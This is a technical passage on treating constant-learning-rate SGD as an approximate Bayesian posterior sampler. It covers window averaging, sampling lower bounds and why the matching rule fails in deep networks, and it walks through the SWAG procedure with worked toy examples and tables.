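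Successive window means are also correlated. Along the flat weight, the correlation between neighbouring windows is 0.73, so a hundred means carry much less information than a hundred independent samples. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Statistical inference using SGD*, discard some steps between windows to reduce the correlation. In the example, discarding 2,000 steps (four epochs) would reduce it to 0.10.

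### How much data the sampler needs

The correction factor is smallest in the flattest direction, and raising η/B brings it closer to 1. But η must stay below 2/h_max, where h_max is the largest curvature, or SGD diverges. In the flattest direction, u is therefore less than 2(N/B)/κ, where κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. Reaching 90% of the posterior variance in every direction requires u to be at least 10, so the number of steps per epoch, N/B, must be more than 5κ. In the example, κ is 100 and N/B is 500, so a stable run falls just short of 90% in the flattest direction.

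If this condition fails, one option is to precondition with an approximation to H⁻¹, as Mandt and colleagues suggest. This evens out the curvatures and leaves the first factor of the variance unchanged, because the preconditioner cancels just as η does. Another is to use a smaller batch, which raises N/B but requires more steps per epoch. Li and colleagues average over longer windows. The distribution of means over m epochs is too narrow by a factor of √m, so they multiply each mean's deviation from the centre by √m. The table gives the share of the posterior variance that each option recovers in the two-weight example.

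| Setting | Epochs per sample | Steep weight | Flat weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.1, B = 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| η = 1, B = 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| η = 0.1, B = 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Step matrix 0.1·H⁻¹, B = 100 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| η = 0.1, B = 100, rescaled 20-epoch window | 20 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Raising η/B widens the region over which the loss must be quadratic and the gradient noise constant, which the table does not show. At η = 1 and B = 100, single iterates have 500 times the posterior variance along the steep weight, so this region is about 22 times as wide as the posterior.

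Negrea and colleagues reject the 2017 claim that one pass is enough, because these requirements are in tension. In their analysis, η/B shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so the iterates concentrate around the optimum as fast as the posterior does. Then u = ηhN/B stays constant as N grows, so the correction factor can be brought closer to 1 by more passes per window but not by more data. In their simulations of a Gaussian model, the limiting formula fitted averages over eight epochs well and averages over one epoch badly. One-epoch averages also departed from it in a logistic regression on a million airline flights, where the formula with the correction term did fit. The 2017 claim holds only if η/B shrinks more slowly than 1/N, which makes the spread of the iterates increase relative to the posterior's as N grows.

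### A test against SGLD and NUTS

Mandt and colleagues tested the sampler on a linear regression built to satisfy its assumptions. They drew 10,000 inputs from a ten-dimensional Gaussian with unit covariance, drew the true weights from the prior, and generated the responses from the model. The sampler used a batch size of 10, windows of 1,000 steps and η = 0.003. They compared it with SGLD, whose step size they lowered over time, and with NUTS, a self-tuning form of HMC. Each method ran for up to 10,000 passes, in 100 independent chains. They measured how quickly the samples gave the right posterior variances.

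From a random start, the window averages recovered more of the posterior's structure than the other two methods. All three did reasonably well when started at the MAP solution. The window averages reached a stable estimate much sooner, but slightly misjudged the smallest variance. The SGLD estimates still varied a lot between chains after 10,000 passes.

This test favoured window averages. Inputs with unit covariance make κ close to 1, so the condition on N/B was easy to meet. The shrinking step size also held SGLD back. When Negrea and colleagues ran SGLD with a fixed step size and a preconditioner, it needed only two to three epochs per effectively independent sample in their three experiments. The comparison supports the theory of window averages where it applies, but provides little evidence of how they would rank against a well-tuned SGLD.

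### At most one independent sample per pass

Mandt and colleagues also argue that no sampler that uses the data only through noisy gradients can do better than one independent sample per pass. Suppose a sampler needed only g < N single-example gradients per independent sample. The mean of M samples would estimate the centre of the posterior with covariance H⁻¹/(NM), using gM gradients. Averaging the iterates of SGD over M passes gives the same covariance using NM gradients. The sampler would then be a better optimiser than iterate averaging, but Polyak and Juditsky's theorem rules this out.

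The argument depends on a Gaussian posterior, a correct model and the other assumptions. Mandt and colleagues concede that problems can violate these assumptions, but see little reason to expect those problems to be easier. They make an exception for methods that use information about the source of the gradient noise. SVRG, for example, occasionally computes the full gradient and uses it to cancel most of the noise in later steps.

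More recent theorems support a number of gradients of this order without the comparison with optimisation. *High-accuracy log-concave sampling with stochastic queries* (Chen, Chewi and colleagues, 2026) studies targets whose negative log density has curvature at least α > 0 everywhere, with light-tailed gradient noise of variance σ². Its sampler needs on the order of κ√d + σ²/α gradients, up to logarithmic factors, and the paper shows that the σ²/α term is unavoidable. For a posterior over one weight, the negative log density is a sum over N examples, so its curvature is α = Nh. Estimating its gradient from one example means multiplying that example's gradient by N, so σ² = N²c. Then σ²/α = Nc/h, which equals N when c = h, so this term amounts to one pass through the data, up to a constant.

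Chatterji, Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Oracle Lower Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Sampling Algorithms*, had proved a bound that looks much larger, σ²d/ε² gradients for an error of ε. Chen, Chewi and colleagues point out that the curvature in its hardest cases shrinks along with ε², so the bound is the same σ²/α gradients in another form. Higher accuracy does require many more gradients if the noise may have heavy tails. Ou and Wang (2026), in *Tight Sampling Complexity with Stochastic Gradient Oracles in Fixed Dimensions*, prove that when only the noise variance is bounded, the smallest possible number of gradients is of order log(1 + κ) + σ²/(αε). For one weight, that is about N/ε gradients, or ten passes over the data at an error of 0.1, up to a constant. The curvature ratio κ adds only a logarithm, whereas for the window average, N/B must grow in proportion to κ. But the samplers in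 these proofs accept or reject each proposed point at random, a step SGD does not have.

Ordinary training uses a fixed training set, and none of these lower bounds covers methods that exploit this. Chen, Chewi and colleagues give an upper bound of about N + κ√(Nd) gradients here and leave the smallest possible number as an open question. In practice, one pass through the data per sample is a good result. Negrea and colleagues measured 1.1 to 1.5 epochs per effectively independent sample for single SGD iterates preconditioned with H⁻¹. On the airline logistic regression, SGD without a preconditioner needed 150 epochs.

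The bound also limits how much computation sampling can save. Estimating a full covariance matrix takes at least d samples, which at one pass each requires on the order of Nd² operations. When there are more examples than weights, finding the optimum with Newton's method and inverting the curvature matrix there takes about the same number. The sampler is attractive when a few samples are enough, or when we need only the few directions in which the posterior is widest.

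### The sandwich covariance and confidence intervals

Without the assumption H = C, the covariance of a long window mean is H⁻¹CH⁻¹/N, where H⁻¹CH⁻¹ is known as the sandwich covariance. This is a frequentist covariance, which measures how much the fitted weights would vary if the model were refitted to another N examples. The posterior covariance, H⁻¹/N, describes which weights remain plausible given the observed data.

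Chen, Lee and colleagues (2016) note in *Statistical Inference for Model Parameters in Stochastic Gradient Descent* that the two agree when the model is correct, because C then equals H. They differ when the model is wrong. Suppose a linear regression assumes noise of variance 1 in the responses, but the real variance is 4. The curvature H stays the same but C is four times as large, so the window means have four times the posterior variance. Their spread then matches the real uncertainty about the best-fitting weights, and the posterior is too narrow. Negrea and colleagues regard this robustness as a benefit of stochastic gradients. Someone who wants the posterior itself should use single iterates with the preconditioner P*, which reproduces the posterior covariance H⁻¹/N whether or not H = C.

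Li and colleagues used window means to compute 95% confidence intervals and measured how often the intervals contained the true weights. The correction factor predicts their results well. One of their experiments was a logistic regression with ten weights, 1,000 examples and nearly indistinguishable classes, so both h and c are about 1/4. The last column of the table gives the width of the standard interval, 0.256, multiplied by the square root of the correction factor.

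| η | Steps per window | u | Coverage | Measured width | Predicted width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 100 | 0.1 | 31% | 0.051 | 0.056 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 2.5 | 87% | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 12.5 | 94% | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 62.5 | 94% | 0.258 | 0.254 |

Bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the model on many resampled data sets, covered the true weights 93% of the time. Window means therefore match this coverage once u is above about 10, but give badly overconfident intervals when u is below 1.

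### The mean over a whole run

The mean of all the iterates from a run of m epochs has covariance H⁻¹CH⁻¹/(mN), which shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. It estimates the centre of the posterior but contains no information about the spread, which is why SWA gives no measure of uncertainty. If H = C, the mean of a 100-epoch run deviates from the centre by about a tenth of a posterior standard deviation in each direction, so a model average over several such means would be far too confident.

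The spread has to come from a separate calculation, such as the variance among window means. SWAG computes it from the individual iterates, and *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives its formulas for the mean and covariance. Chen, Lee and colleagues estimate the sandwich covariance from a run with a falling learning rate, using windows that get longer as the steps get smaller. The spread is harder to estimate than the centre. With a learning rate that falls like i^(−α) over n steps, the error of the centre shrinks like n^(−1/2). *Refining Covariance Matrix Estimation in Stochastic Gradient Descent Through Bias Reduction* (2026) reports that the best earlier covariance estimators that avoid computing curvatures had an error of order n^((α−1)/4), and improves this to n^((α−1)/2), apart from a logarithmic factor. For α just above 1/2, the error falls from about n^(−1/8)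 to n^(−1/4).

Even the mean of the iterates is slightly off when the loss is asymmetric around its minimum, by an amount proportional to η. Keslin and Wu show, for strongly convex losses, that lowering η reduces this shift but makes the effect of the starting point last longer, and that in general no choice of η removes both errors from the plain average. Discarding the early iterates allows a smaller η. Another option is to run SGD at η and at 2η and subtract the second mean from twice the first, which cancels the main part of the shift. The resulting estimate has the same covariance as the mean of a single run if both runs use the same examples in the same order, and five times that covariance if the examples are independent.

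## Why the matching rule fails in deep networks

The formulas for η* and the covariance of the window means assume a bowl-shaped loss, constant Gaussian gradient noise of full rank, and small steps. Maddox and colleagues tested these assumptions on the image classifiers VGG-16 and PreResNet-164, trained on CIFAR-100. They estimated the gradient noise during training and used its trace in the momentum-corrected formula for η*. This gave a learning rate of about 4, and even the lowest estimates were between 1 and 3, whereas practitioners train these networks at 0.1 or 0.01.

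Plain SGD would diverge in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so a rate of 4 is unusable if the curvature exceeds 0.5 in any direction. The formula for η* also implies that iterates at the usual rates lie much too close together. Under its assumptions, the temperature averaged over all directions is η/η*, which is 0.025 for a rate of 0.1 and an η* of 4. On average, posterior samples would then exceed the minimum training loss by forty times as much as SGD's iterates do.

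The trace of the noise covariance changed somewhat over a full training run but barely changed during the last phase at a fixed learning rate. This doesn't show that the covariance itself was constant, because a matrix's entries can change while its trace stays the same. The assumption about curvature did worse. At the end of training, the Hessian of PreResNet-164 had a largest eigenvalue of 3,580 and a smallest of −272. Normalising the loss differently would change the size of these numbers but not their signs. In a direction with negative curvature, each step enlarges a deviation, so the iterates have no stationary variance there. The Gaussian approximation to the posterior, with covariance H⁻¹/N, would need a negative variance in that direction.

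### A valley in place of a bowl

A toy network with two weights, a and b, reproduces much of this. Its input is always 1 and its output is ab. The labels scatter around 1 with variance σ², and the loss is half the squared error. Every pair with ab = 1 is a minimum, so the minima form a curve. At each minimum, the loss has curvature a² + b² across the curve and zero along it. Near the curve, the Hessian can have a negative eigenvalue. When a = b and ab = 1.1, for example, its eigenvalues are 2.3 and −0.1. A negative eigenvalue at the end of training may therefore arise only because the minima lie on a curve rather than a straight line.

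In a real network the valley has many dimensions. Fitting N examples with q outputs each imposes qN conditions on the d weights. In the standard setting of *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025), the weights with zero loss therefore form a surface of dimension d − qN. In that setting, a network with a million weights and ten outputs, trained on 50,000 examples, has 500,000 flat directions at every solution. This count applies to losses that can reach zero, such as the squared error. Cross-entropy reaches zero only at infinitely large weights, so its valley floor slopes slightly.

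Weight decay gives the flat directions a little curvature but no noise, since it adds the same gradient to every batch. With the prior and data of the HMC experiment on CIFAR-10, this curvature is 0.00012. The posterior in a flat direction is about as wide as the prior, with a standard deviation of 0.45. SGD instead shrinks the weights towards zero in these directions, with no gradient noise to spread them out again. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 100, a deviation takes about 82,000 steps, or 200 epochs, to shrink to a third of its size.

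The starting point largely determines where along the valley a run ends up. If g is the difference between ab and the batch's mean label, one SGD step changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². In the limit of small steps, a² − b² stays constant. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) finds the same behaviour in larger networks. With more hidden units than the task needs, the Hessian at the minima gains many zero eigenvalues, and in the limit of small learning rates the run stays on the part of the solution set determined by its random initial weights.

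At a finite learning rate, the toy network does move along its valley towards a = b, the flattest point of the curve, but slowly. With η = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and B = 100, a² − b² shrinks by about one part in 100,000 per step. The posterior covers a long stretch of the curve, limited only by the prior. It also covers the mirror-image valley where a and b are both negative, which a run that starts with positive weights is very unlikely to reach.

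### Noise in few directions, and different in each place

In the toy network, the gradient for one example is (ab − y) times the vector (b, a), where y is the label. At any minimum this vector points straight across the valley, so the noise has no component along the valley. The trace of C is σ²(a² + b²), which is 2σ² at a = b = 1 and 9.1σ² at a = 3, b = 1/3. The matched learning rate at the first point is therefore 4.6 times the rate at the second, although the network gives the same output at both points.

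Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, measured the gradient noise of small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank of the noise covariance C was 0.3% to 2% of the number of weights. Its eigenvalues were almost the same at 20%, 40% and 100% of training. This supports treating the eigenvalues of C as constant, but doesn't show whether its eigenvectors rotate.

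The low rank of the gradient noise probably explains much of the oversized η*. The formula averages the total noise over all d weights, so if most directions have no noise, the average is tiny and η* is large. Maddox and colleagues suggest replacing d with the rank of the noise or an effective number of parameters. With ranks of 0.3% to 2% of d, an η* of 4 would fall to between 0.012 and 0.08, which is close to the rates in use, though these ranks come from other networks. Replacing d would correct the learning rate, but the iterates would still have almost no spread in the directions without noise.

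The noise also has the wrong proportions within the noisy directions. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) reject the common simplification that C is proportional to H, because that proportionality requires the network's probabilities to match the distribution of the labels. Since training labels are fixed, the network would have to give every correct label probability 1, which requires infinite weights. They derive instead that C is proportional to the average of the squared per-example Hessians, whereas H is the average of the unsquared Hessians. In fully connected layers, they found that the noise variance c grows roughly like h^γ, where h is the curvature and γ was close to 1 for squared error and between 1 and 2 for cross-entropy.

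An exponent γ above 1 makes the mismatch with the posterior worse. The iterates' variance in a direction is proportional to c/h, so it grows like h^(γ−1), while the posterior variance falls like 1/h. If γ is 1.5 and two directions have curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the iterates have ten times as much variance along the steep direction as along the flat one, whereas the posterior has a hundredth as much.

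By contrast, when Maddox and colleagues plotted the training loss of PreResNet-164 along the directions in which the iterates varied most, the loss was widest where the variance was largest. The run may still have been moving along a valley in the loss, which would add variance in flat directions. The plots also cover few directions, since 140 snapshots, one per epoch, span at most 139 directions. Maddox and colleagues themselves expect the iterates to underestimate the variance along a random direction.

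The noise can also disappear. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that multiply several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, of which the toy network is the smallest example. The gradient noise comes partly from the remaining error and partly from random errors in the labels. Without label noise, the gradient noise vanishes at the minimum, and the stationary distribution of each learned feature collapses to a point. With label noise, the distribution is roughly Gaussian, with a variance proportional to ησ²/B. The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, but simulations without these conditions behaved similarly. A large classifier that fits clean training labels perfectly is closer to the case without label noise, so its iterates may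 hardly spread.

Normalisation layers, which most image classifiers contain, make the output independent of the overall size of the weights before them. Weight decay then no longer acts as a prior on the function. It shrinks the weights, so each step changes their direction more. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the noise is equal in all directions, the temperature is proportional to the square root of the learning rate times the weight decay. Doubling the learning rate therefore raises the temperature by only 41%, and changing the weight decay to express a different prior also changes the temperature.

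Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested this on a narrow ResNet-18 with 43,692 weights, trained on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at many settings. The size of the weights followed the theory except when both the learning rate and the weight decay were large. The noise variance, which the theory treats as constant, changed with the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. They chose a narrow network partly because, when a network has more weights than it needs, gradient noise behaves differently at small learning rates and training heads toward a minimum.

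### Whether the noise has a finite variance

η* also requires C to exist. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that gradient noise follows an α-stable distribution, a family in which the tail index α determines how common extreme values are. At α = 2 the distribution is Gaussian. *Privacy of SGD under Gaussian or Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2024) gives the standard properties of the family, including an infinite variance for every α below 2. In that case tr(C) is infinite and the formula gives an η* of zero. Larger batches would also help less. At α = 1.5, a batch of 100 reduces the noise by a factor of 4.6 instead of 10, so η/B no longer determines the spread. A longer study, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), varied the network size and the batch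 size and found the noise far from Gaussian even in large batches.

Two later papers dispute this. According to *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021), the usual estimates of α assume that the data are α-stable, so they cannot be used to test that assumption. It measured Gaussian behaviour once the batch was large enough. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) applied four tail diagnostics and consistently found light tails. It also points out that the weights can have a heavy-tailed stationary distribution even when the gradient noise is light-tailed. In linear regression, for example, each step multiplies a weight's deviation by a random factor 1 − ηh, where h is the batch's curvature, and several factors with magnitude above 1 can make the deviation very large.

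η* can be defined only if C exists. A finite training set gives only finitely many possible batch gradients at any setting of the weights, so the gradients are bounded and C always exists. The noise need not be Gaussian, but by the central limit theorem this matters little when the steps are small. At large learning rates, single extreme steps can still matter.

### A modified loss, and possibly loops

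Chaudhari and Soatto also analyze SGD with uneven noise, writing its stationary distribution as exp(−Φ(θ)/T), where T = η/(2B) and Φ depends on the loss and the noise. Φ equals the loss only if the noise is the same in all directions and at all positions. In the earlier two-weight example, where H and C are both diag(1, 0.01), Φ is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), which is equally steep along both weights even though the loss is a hundred times steeper along the first than along the second.

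The stationary distribution minimises the average of Φ minus η/(2B) times the entropy, so SGD performs a kind of variational inference, but for Φ instead of the training loss and with a uniform prior. If the noise varies across weight space, the most probable weights can also differ from the minima of the loss by an amount proportional to η/B.

Chaudhari and Soatto also claim that the iterates travel in closed loops. They assume that the part of the gradient with no counterpart in Φ only moves probability around without concentrating it anywhere, in which case it drives the weights along contours of equal probability. To test this, they trained a small fully connected network for 100,000 epochs on MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. They fixed the learning rate at 0.001 after the first 1,000 epochs and saved the weights after every epoch. The changes in the weights had low-frequency components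 that pure random jitter would lack, and the weights remained correlated over long stretches of the run.

Slow drift along a valley would leave similar traces, so this is weak evidence for loops. Uneven noise alone doesn't produce loops, because in a quadratic bowl with constant noise the circulating part is zero whenever C and H share the same axes, however unequal the noise is. Zhang and colleagues found that the axes nearly coincide in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The average correlation between the noise in different curvature directions was 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise matrix. Any loops caused by misaligned axes are therefore probably weak, though noise that varies with position could cause others.

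### Basins and degenerate regions

Over an unlimited run, SGD would also move between basins. *A dynamical systems view of training generative models and the memorization phenomenon* (2026) describes how, as the step size goes to zero, the stationary distribution concentrates on the lowest points of a potential that in general differs from the loss. Among equally low points, it puts more weight on those where the potential is flat. The posterior also puts more weight on flat basins, because they contain more volume. But with small steps SGD almost never leaves a deep basin, so a run of practical length samples only the one it has entered.

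Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures volume even around degenerate minima, where the Hessian has zero eigenvalues. Near a minimum, the volume of weights with a loss below ε shrinks like ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors, where λ is the local learning coefficient. λ is d/2 in a d-dimensional bowl and smaller in degenerate regions. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero on both axes. One unit from the origin, it stays below 0.0001 within 0.1 of the line x₁ = 0, where λ is 1/4, but only within 0.01 of the line x₂ = 0, where λ is 1/2.

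Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, uses losses of this form to show where added noise takes the weights. With equal noise in all directions, a process that starts on the line x₂ = 0 should drift along it until it reaches the line x₁ = 0, and then stay there. For general smooth losses, he derives candidate limiting dynamics that also drift towards more degenerate regions, where the posterior concentrates. He leaves convergence unproven, and his method does not cover the uneven noise of SGD. Corlouer and colleagues cite work in which SGD slows down along degenerate directions and can get stuck there, while Langevin dynamics does not.

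Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, combine the volume of a region with how easily SGD can reach it. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material whose pores are the regions of low loss. The learning coefficient λ measures the volume of the pores, and the spectral dimension s measures how fast SGD spreads through them. These give a diffusion coefficient D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/s), where ξ is the averaging length scale. The local steady state is proportional to exp(−L/D) in suitable units. For m examples, this corresponds to a posterior with temperature mD, which varies between regions because λ does.

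The theory predicts that the distance the weights have travelled grows like a small power of time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker fitted this law to three language models and three image classifiers, with an r² of at least 0.98 for each. But the law has two free constants, so it would also fit many other processes that slow down. For the two ResNets, the fitted exponent was 0.004 after 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so the curve rises by only about 3% between the first step and the last.

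They compared SGD with the posterior only on a toy problem, 512 points in two interleaved half-moons and a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They trained 500 networks from random starts, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared how often SGD and SGLD landed in each. SGD favoured one cluster too strongly. After the correction with ξ = 0.5, the KL divergence between the two distributions was 0.009. This close match is weaker evidence for the correction than it appears, because they selected ξ by its effect on the fit and started SGLD from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and lowest λ. The fitted ξ even determines the direction of the correction. Since s is at most λ, the exponent in D is never positive, so a ξ below 1 makes D larger where λ is large, and a ξ above 1 makes it smaller.

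The theory also has a gap. The proof replaces the noise matrix with the single number D by letting η/B go to zero, which brings the matrix arbitrarily close to a multiple of the identity only by shrinking all its entries. The ratios between directions stay the same. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also concede that there may be no equilibrium if label noise keeps the weights circulating. The temperature plausibly varies between regions, as it does in the toy network, but their experiments do not establish this for large networks.

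### Agreement over functions

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, found much closer agreement by comparing functions instead of weights. They treated two networks as the same function if their labels matched on every test input. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from random starts, stopped each at the first epoch without training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. The tasks were binary classifications of digits, clothing, film reviews and radar signals.

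A Gaussian process, which describes a network with random weights and infinitely wide layers, provided estimates of the Bayesian probability of the same functions. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and several optimisers. The Bayesian probabilities of functions that fit the training data ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and SGD mostly found the few most probable ones. The smaller differences that remained depended on the optimiser, batch size and learning rate.

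Two distributions over weights can have almost nothing in common and still give the same distribution over functions. In the toy network, all points with ab = 1 have the same output, so an SGD run that stays at a = b = 1 makes the same predictions as a posterior spread along the whole curve. Reordering the units in a hidden layer of 64 also leaves the function unchanged, and there are about 10⁸⁹ orderings. The posterior covers all these copies equally, while a run stays near one of them. Predictions depend on the distribution over functions, so a poor match over weights does not by itself rule out good model averages.

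But Mingard and colleagues trained networks from separate random starts, whereas the iterates of one constant-rate SGD run all lie in the same basin. They also stopped training at zero errors, before any stationary distribution could form. And because they compared only labels, a network that gives the right answer probability 0.51 counts as the same function as one that gives it 0.99. Their result therefore provides no evidence about confidence, which model averaging is supposed to improve. They also mention a study that used Monte Carlo sampling on finite-width networks and found larger differences between SGD and the posterior.

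### Choosing the learning rate on held-out data

Because no formula reliably gives the learning rate, Maddox and colleagues recommend choosing the value with the best likelihood on a validation set. Each rate should be scored by the NLL of the averaged predictions, since single iterates can be poor classifiers even at a rate that works well for averaging. The search should also include rates higher than those that suit ordinary training. Sadrtdinov and colleagues cite their earlier finding that the best rates for weight averaging are often too high for training to converge.

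Batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay also change the spread of the iterates, so a learning rate tuned with one set of values may be wrong for another. Tuning sets the overall temperature to whatever value predicts best on the validation data, which may not be the temperature of 1 that defines the exact Bayesian posterior. It cannot correct the shape of the distribution or make the iterates reach other basins, and the tuned rate may not suit data unlike the validation set.

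A single learning rate also determines both which solutions SGD reaches and how widely the iterates spread around them. Maddox and colleagues tried to separate these effects by multiplying the covariance of SWAG's Gaussian by a constant before drawing networks from it. One can then choose this constant on the validation set too, without another training run.

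## Fitting and sampling a Gaussian from one training run

SWAG measures the spread of the iterates during a run, whereas the matching rule predicts it from theory. The result depends on about eight choices, and there is little evidence for some of them.

### The procedure

The algorithm of Maddox and colleagues has these steps:

1. Train a network as usual, with weight decay. Use its weights θ₀ as the first value of a running mean, and their squares as the first value of a running second moment.
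2. Continue training with SGD at a fixed learning rate η.
3. At regular intervals, usually once per epoch, collect the current weights θ and change the running mean to (n·mean + θ)/(n + 1), where n is the number of networks already in the mean, including θ₀. Update the second moment in the same way with the square of each weight.
4. Subtract the new mean from θ and store the difference as a column of a matrix D. Keep only the latest K columns.
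5. When the run ends, subtract the squared mean from the second moment to get the variance of each weight. These variances form the diagonal matrix Σ_diag, and the final mean is the SWA network, θ_SWA.
6. Draw M networks from the Gaussian.
7. If the network has batch-normalisation layers, recompute their statistics for each drawn network.
8. For each input, average the probabilities that the M networks predict.

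The Gaussian has mean θ_SWA and covariance

Σ_SWAG = ½ [Σ_diag + DDᵀ/(K − 1)]

The matrix DDᵀ/(K − 1) has rank at most K and records how the weights moved together. Drawing a network does not require the full d × d covariance matrix:

θ̃ = θ_SWA + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

Here z₁ contains d independent standard normal numbers and z₂ contains K of them. Most of the computation is multiplying D by z₂, which takes Kd multiplications. For an image classifier with 25.6 million weights and K = 20, that is about half a billion multiplications, fewer than the network needs to classify one photograph.

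The factor ½ corrects for counting each weight's variance twice, once in each matrix. It also halves the covariances between weights, which appear only in DDᵀ. The toy network from the previous section, with weights a and b and output ab, shows the effect. Suppose SGD starts at a = b = 1 and we collect two more networks, with K = 2.

| Network | a | b | Running mean | Column added to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
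| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | (1.0, 1.0) | none |
| First collected | 1.2 | 0.8 | (1.1, 0.9) | (0.1, −0.1) |
| Second collected | 0.8 | 1.2 | (1.0, 1.0) | (−0.2, 0.2) |

Across the three networks, b falls by exactly as much as a rises, so the correlation between them is −1. Σ_diag gives each weight a variance of 0.027 and DDᵀ gives 0.05, so SWAG's variance is their average, 0.038. The covariance is −0.025, which makes the correlation only −0.65. Networks drawn from this Gaussian therefore tend to lie farther from the valley ab = 1 than the three collected networks. With z₁ = (1, 1) and z₂ = (1, 0), for example, a is 1.19, b is 1.04 and the output is 1.24, whereas the collected networks have outputs of 1 or 0.96. The drawn networks' loss exceeds the minimum by 0.015 on average, compared with 0.0005 for the collected networks.

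### Learning rate and optimiser

Since η* is far too large for deep networks, practitioners find the learning rate by trial. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* tested 21 rates between 0.0001 and 0.1 for each of 30 trained networks per task, and kept the rate with the best log predictive density on validation data. The rate for the SWA network was selected separately, since the rate that gives the best mean may not give the best Gaussian. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) tried five rates between 0.0001 and 0.01 for two networks that label sleep stages in recordings from rodents. They chose 0.001 for one network and 0.0003 for the other, ten and three times the rate they had used for ordinary training. In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank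 Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) tried many schedules for a language model and settled on a constant rate, half the highest rate they had used in fine-tuning.

These searches can take more computation than the rest of the method. Trying 21 learning rates for 100 epochs each takes 2,100 epochs, for image classifiers originally trained for 100. Descriptions of SWAG as requiring one training run leave out these searches. A coarse search followed by tuning the covariance scale, which requires no further training, takes much less computation.

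Sørensen and colleagues selected the rate by macro F1 score, which depends only on the predicted labels, so a rate that improved the probabilities without changing any labels did not score higher.

The optimiser that explores around a trained network can differ from the one that trained it. To predict a molecular property, *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.0005, then switched to SGD and searched 30 rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁶. The SGD rates are probably so much lower because AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient and SGD does not. A rate from Adam or AdamW therefore doesn't indicate the right rate for SGD.

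Maddox and colleagues used SGD with momentum almost throughout, but switched to Adam for one small regression data set on which SGD had trouble converging. They also suggest using Adam more generally as a direction for future work. Under the theory for quadratic losses, an optimiser like Adam acts like the square-root preconditioner, so it changes the shape of the distribution of iterates as well as its size.

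### Length of the run and collection interval

The table compares the settings that Maddox and colleagues used in 2019 with those of the 2025 study of ensembles and the 2026 study of sleep recordings.

| Task | Run at the fixed rate | Networks collected | K | Networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 2019 | 140 epochs | 140 | 20 | 30 |
| ImageNet, 2019 | 10 epochs | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| CIFAR, text and molecules, 2025 | 100 epochs | 100 | 100 | 200 |
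| Largest CIFAR network, 2025 | 25 epochs | 25 | 25 | 200 |
| Sleep recordings, 2026 | 5.7 epochs | 200 | 100 | 30 |

The theory for quadratic losses explains why the length of the run matters more than the number of networks collected. A run measures the spread of the iterates around their own mean, and that mean also moves, so the measured variance is too small by the variance of the mean. For a direction with curvature h and a run of s steps, the expected share of the true variance is

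1 − (2/u) · [1 − (1 − e⁻ᵘ)/u], where u = ηhs

In the earlier two-weight example, with η = 0.1 and 500 steps per epoch, one epoch recovers 96% of the iterates' variance along the steep weight but only 15% along the flat one. Ten epochs recover 68% along the flat weight, and 140 epochs recover 97%. Collecting the weights more often during a one-epoch run does not raise the flat weight's 15%, because the extra networks are nearly identical to those collected just before and after them.

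The 2026 study collected a network about every 45 steps over about 9,000 steps. A run of this length cannot measure the spread in directions where a deviation takes much longer than 9,000 steps to decay. The researchers raised the learning rate gradually over the first 0.14 epochs and collected no networks during that time, which is sensible when the fixed rate is well above the rate at which training ended.

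Maddox and colleagues greatly improved SWAG's performance on recurrent language models by updating the mean after every batch instead of every epoch. They also tried estimating the covariance from window averages, as the theory suggests, but saw no improvement.

### How many columns to keep

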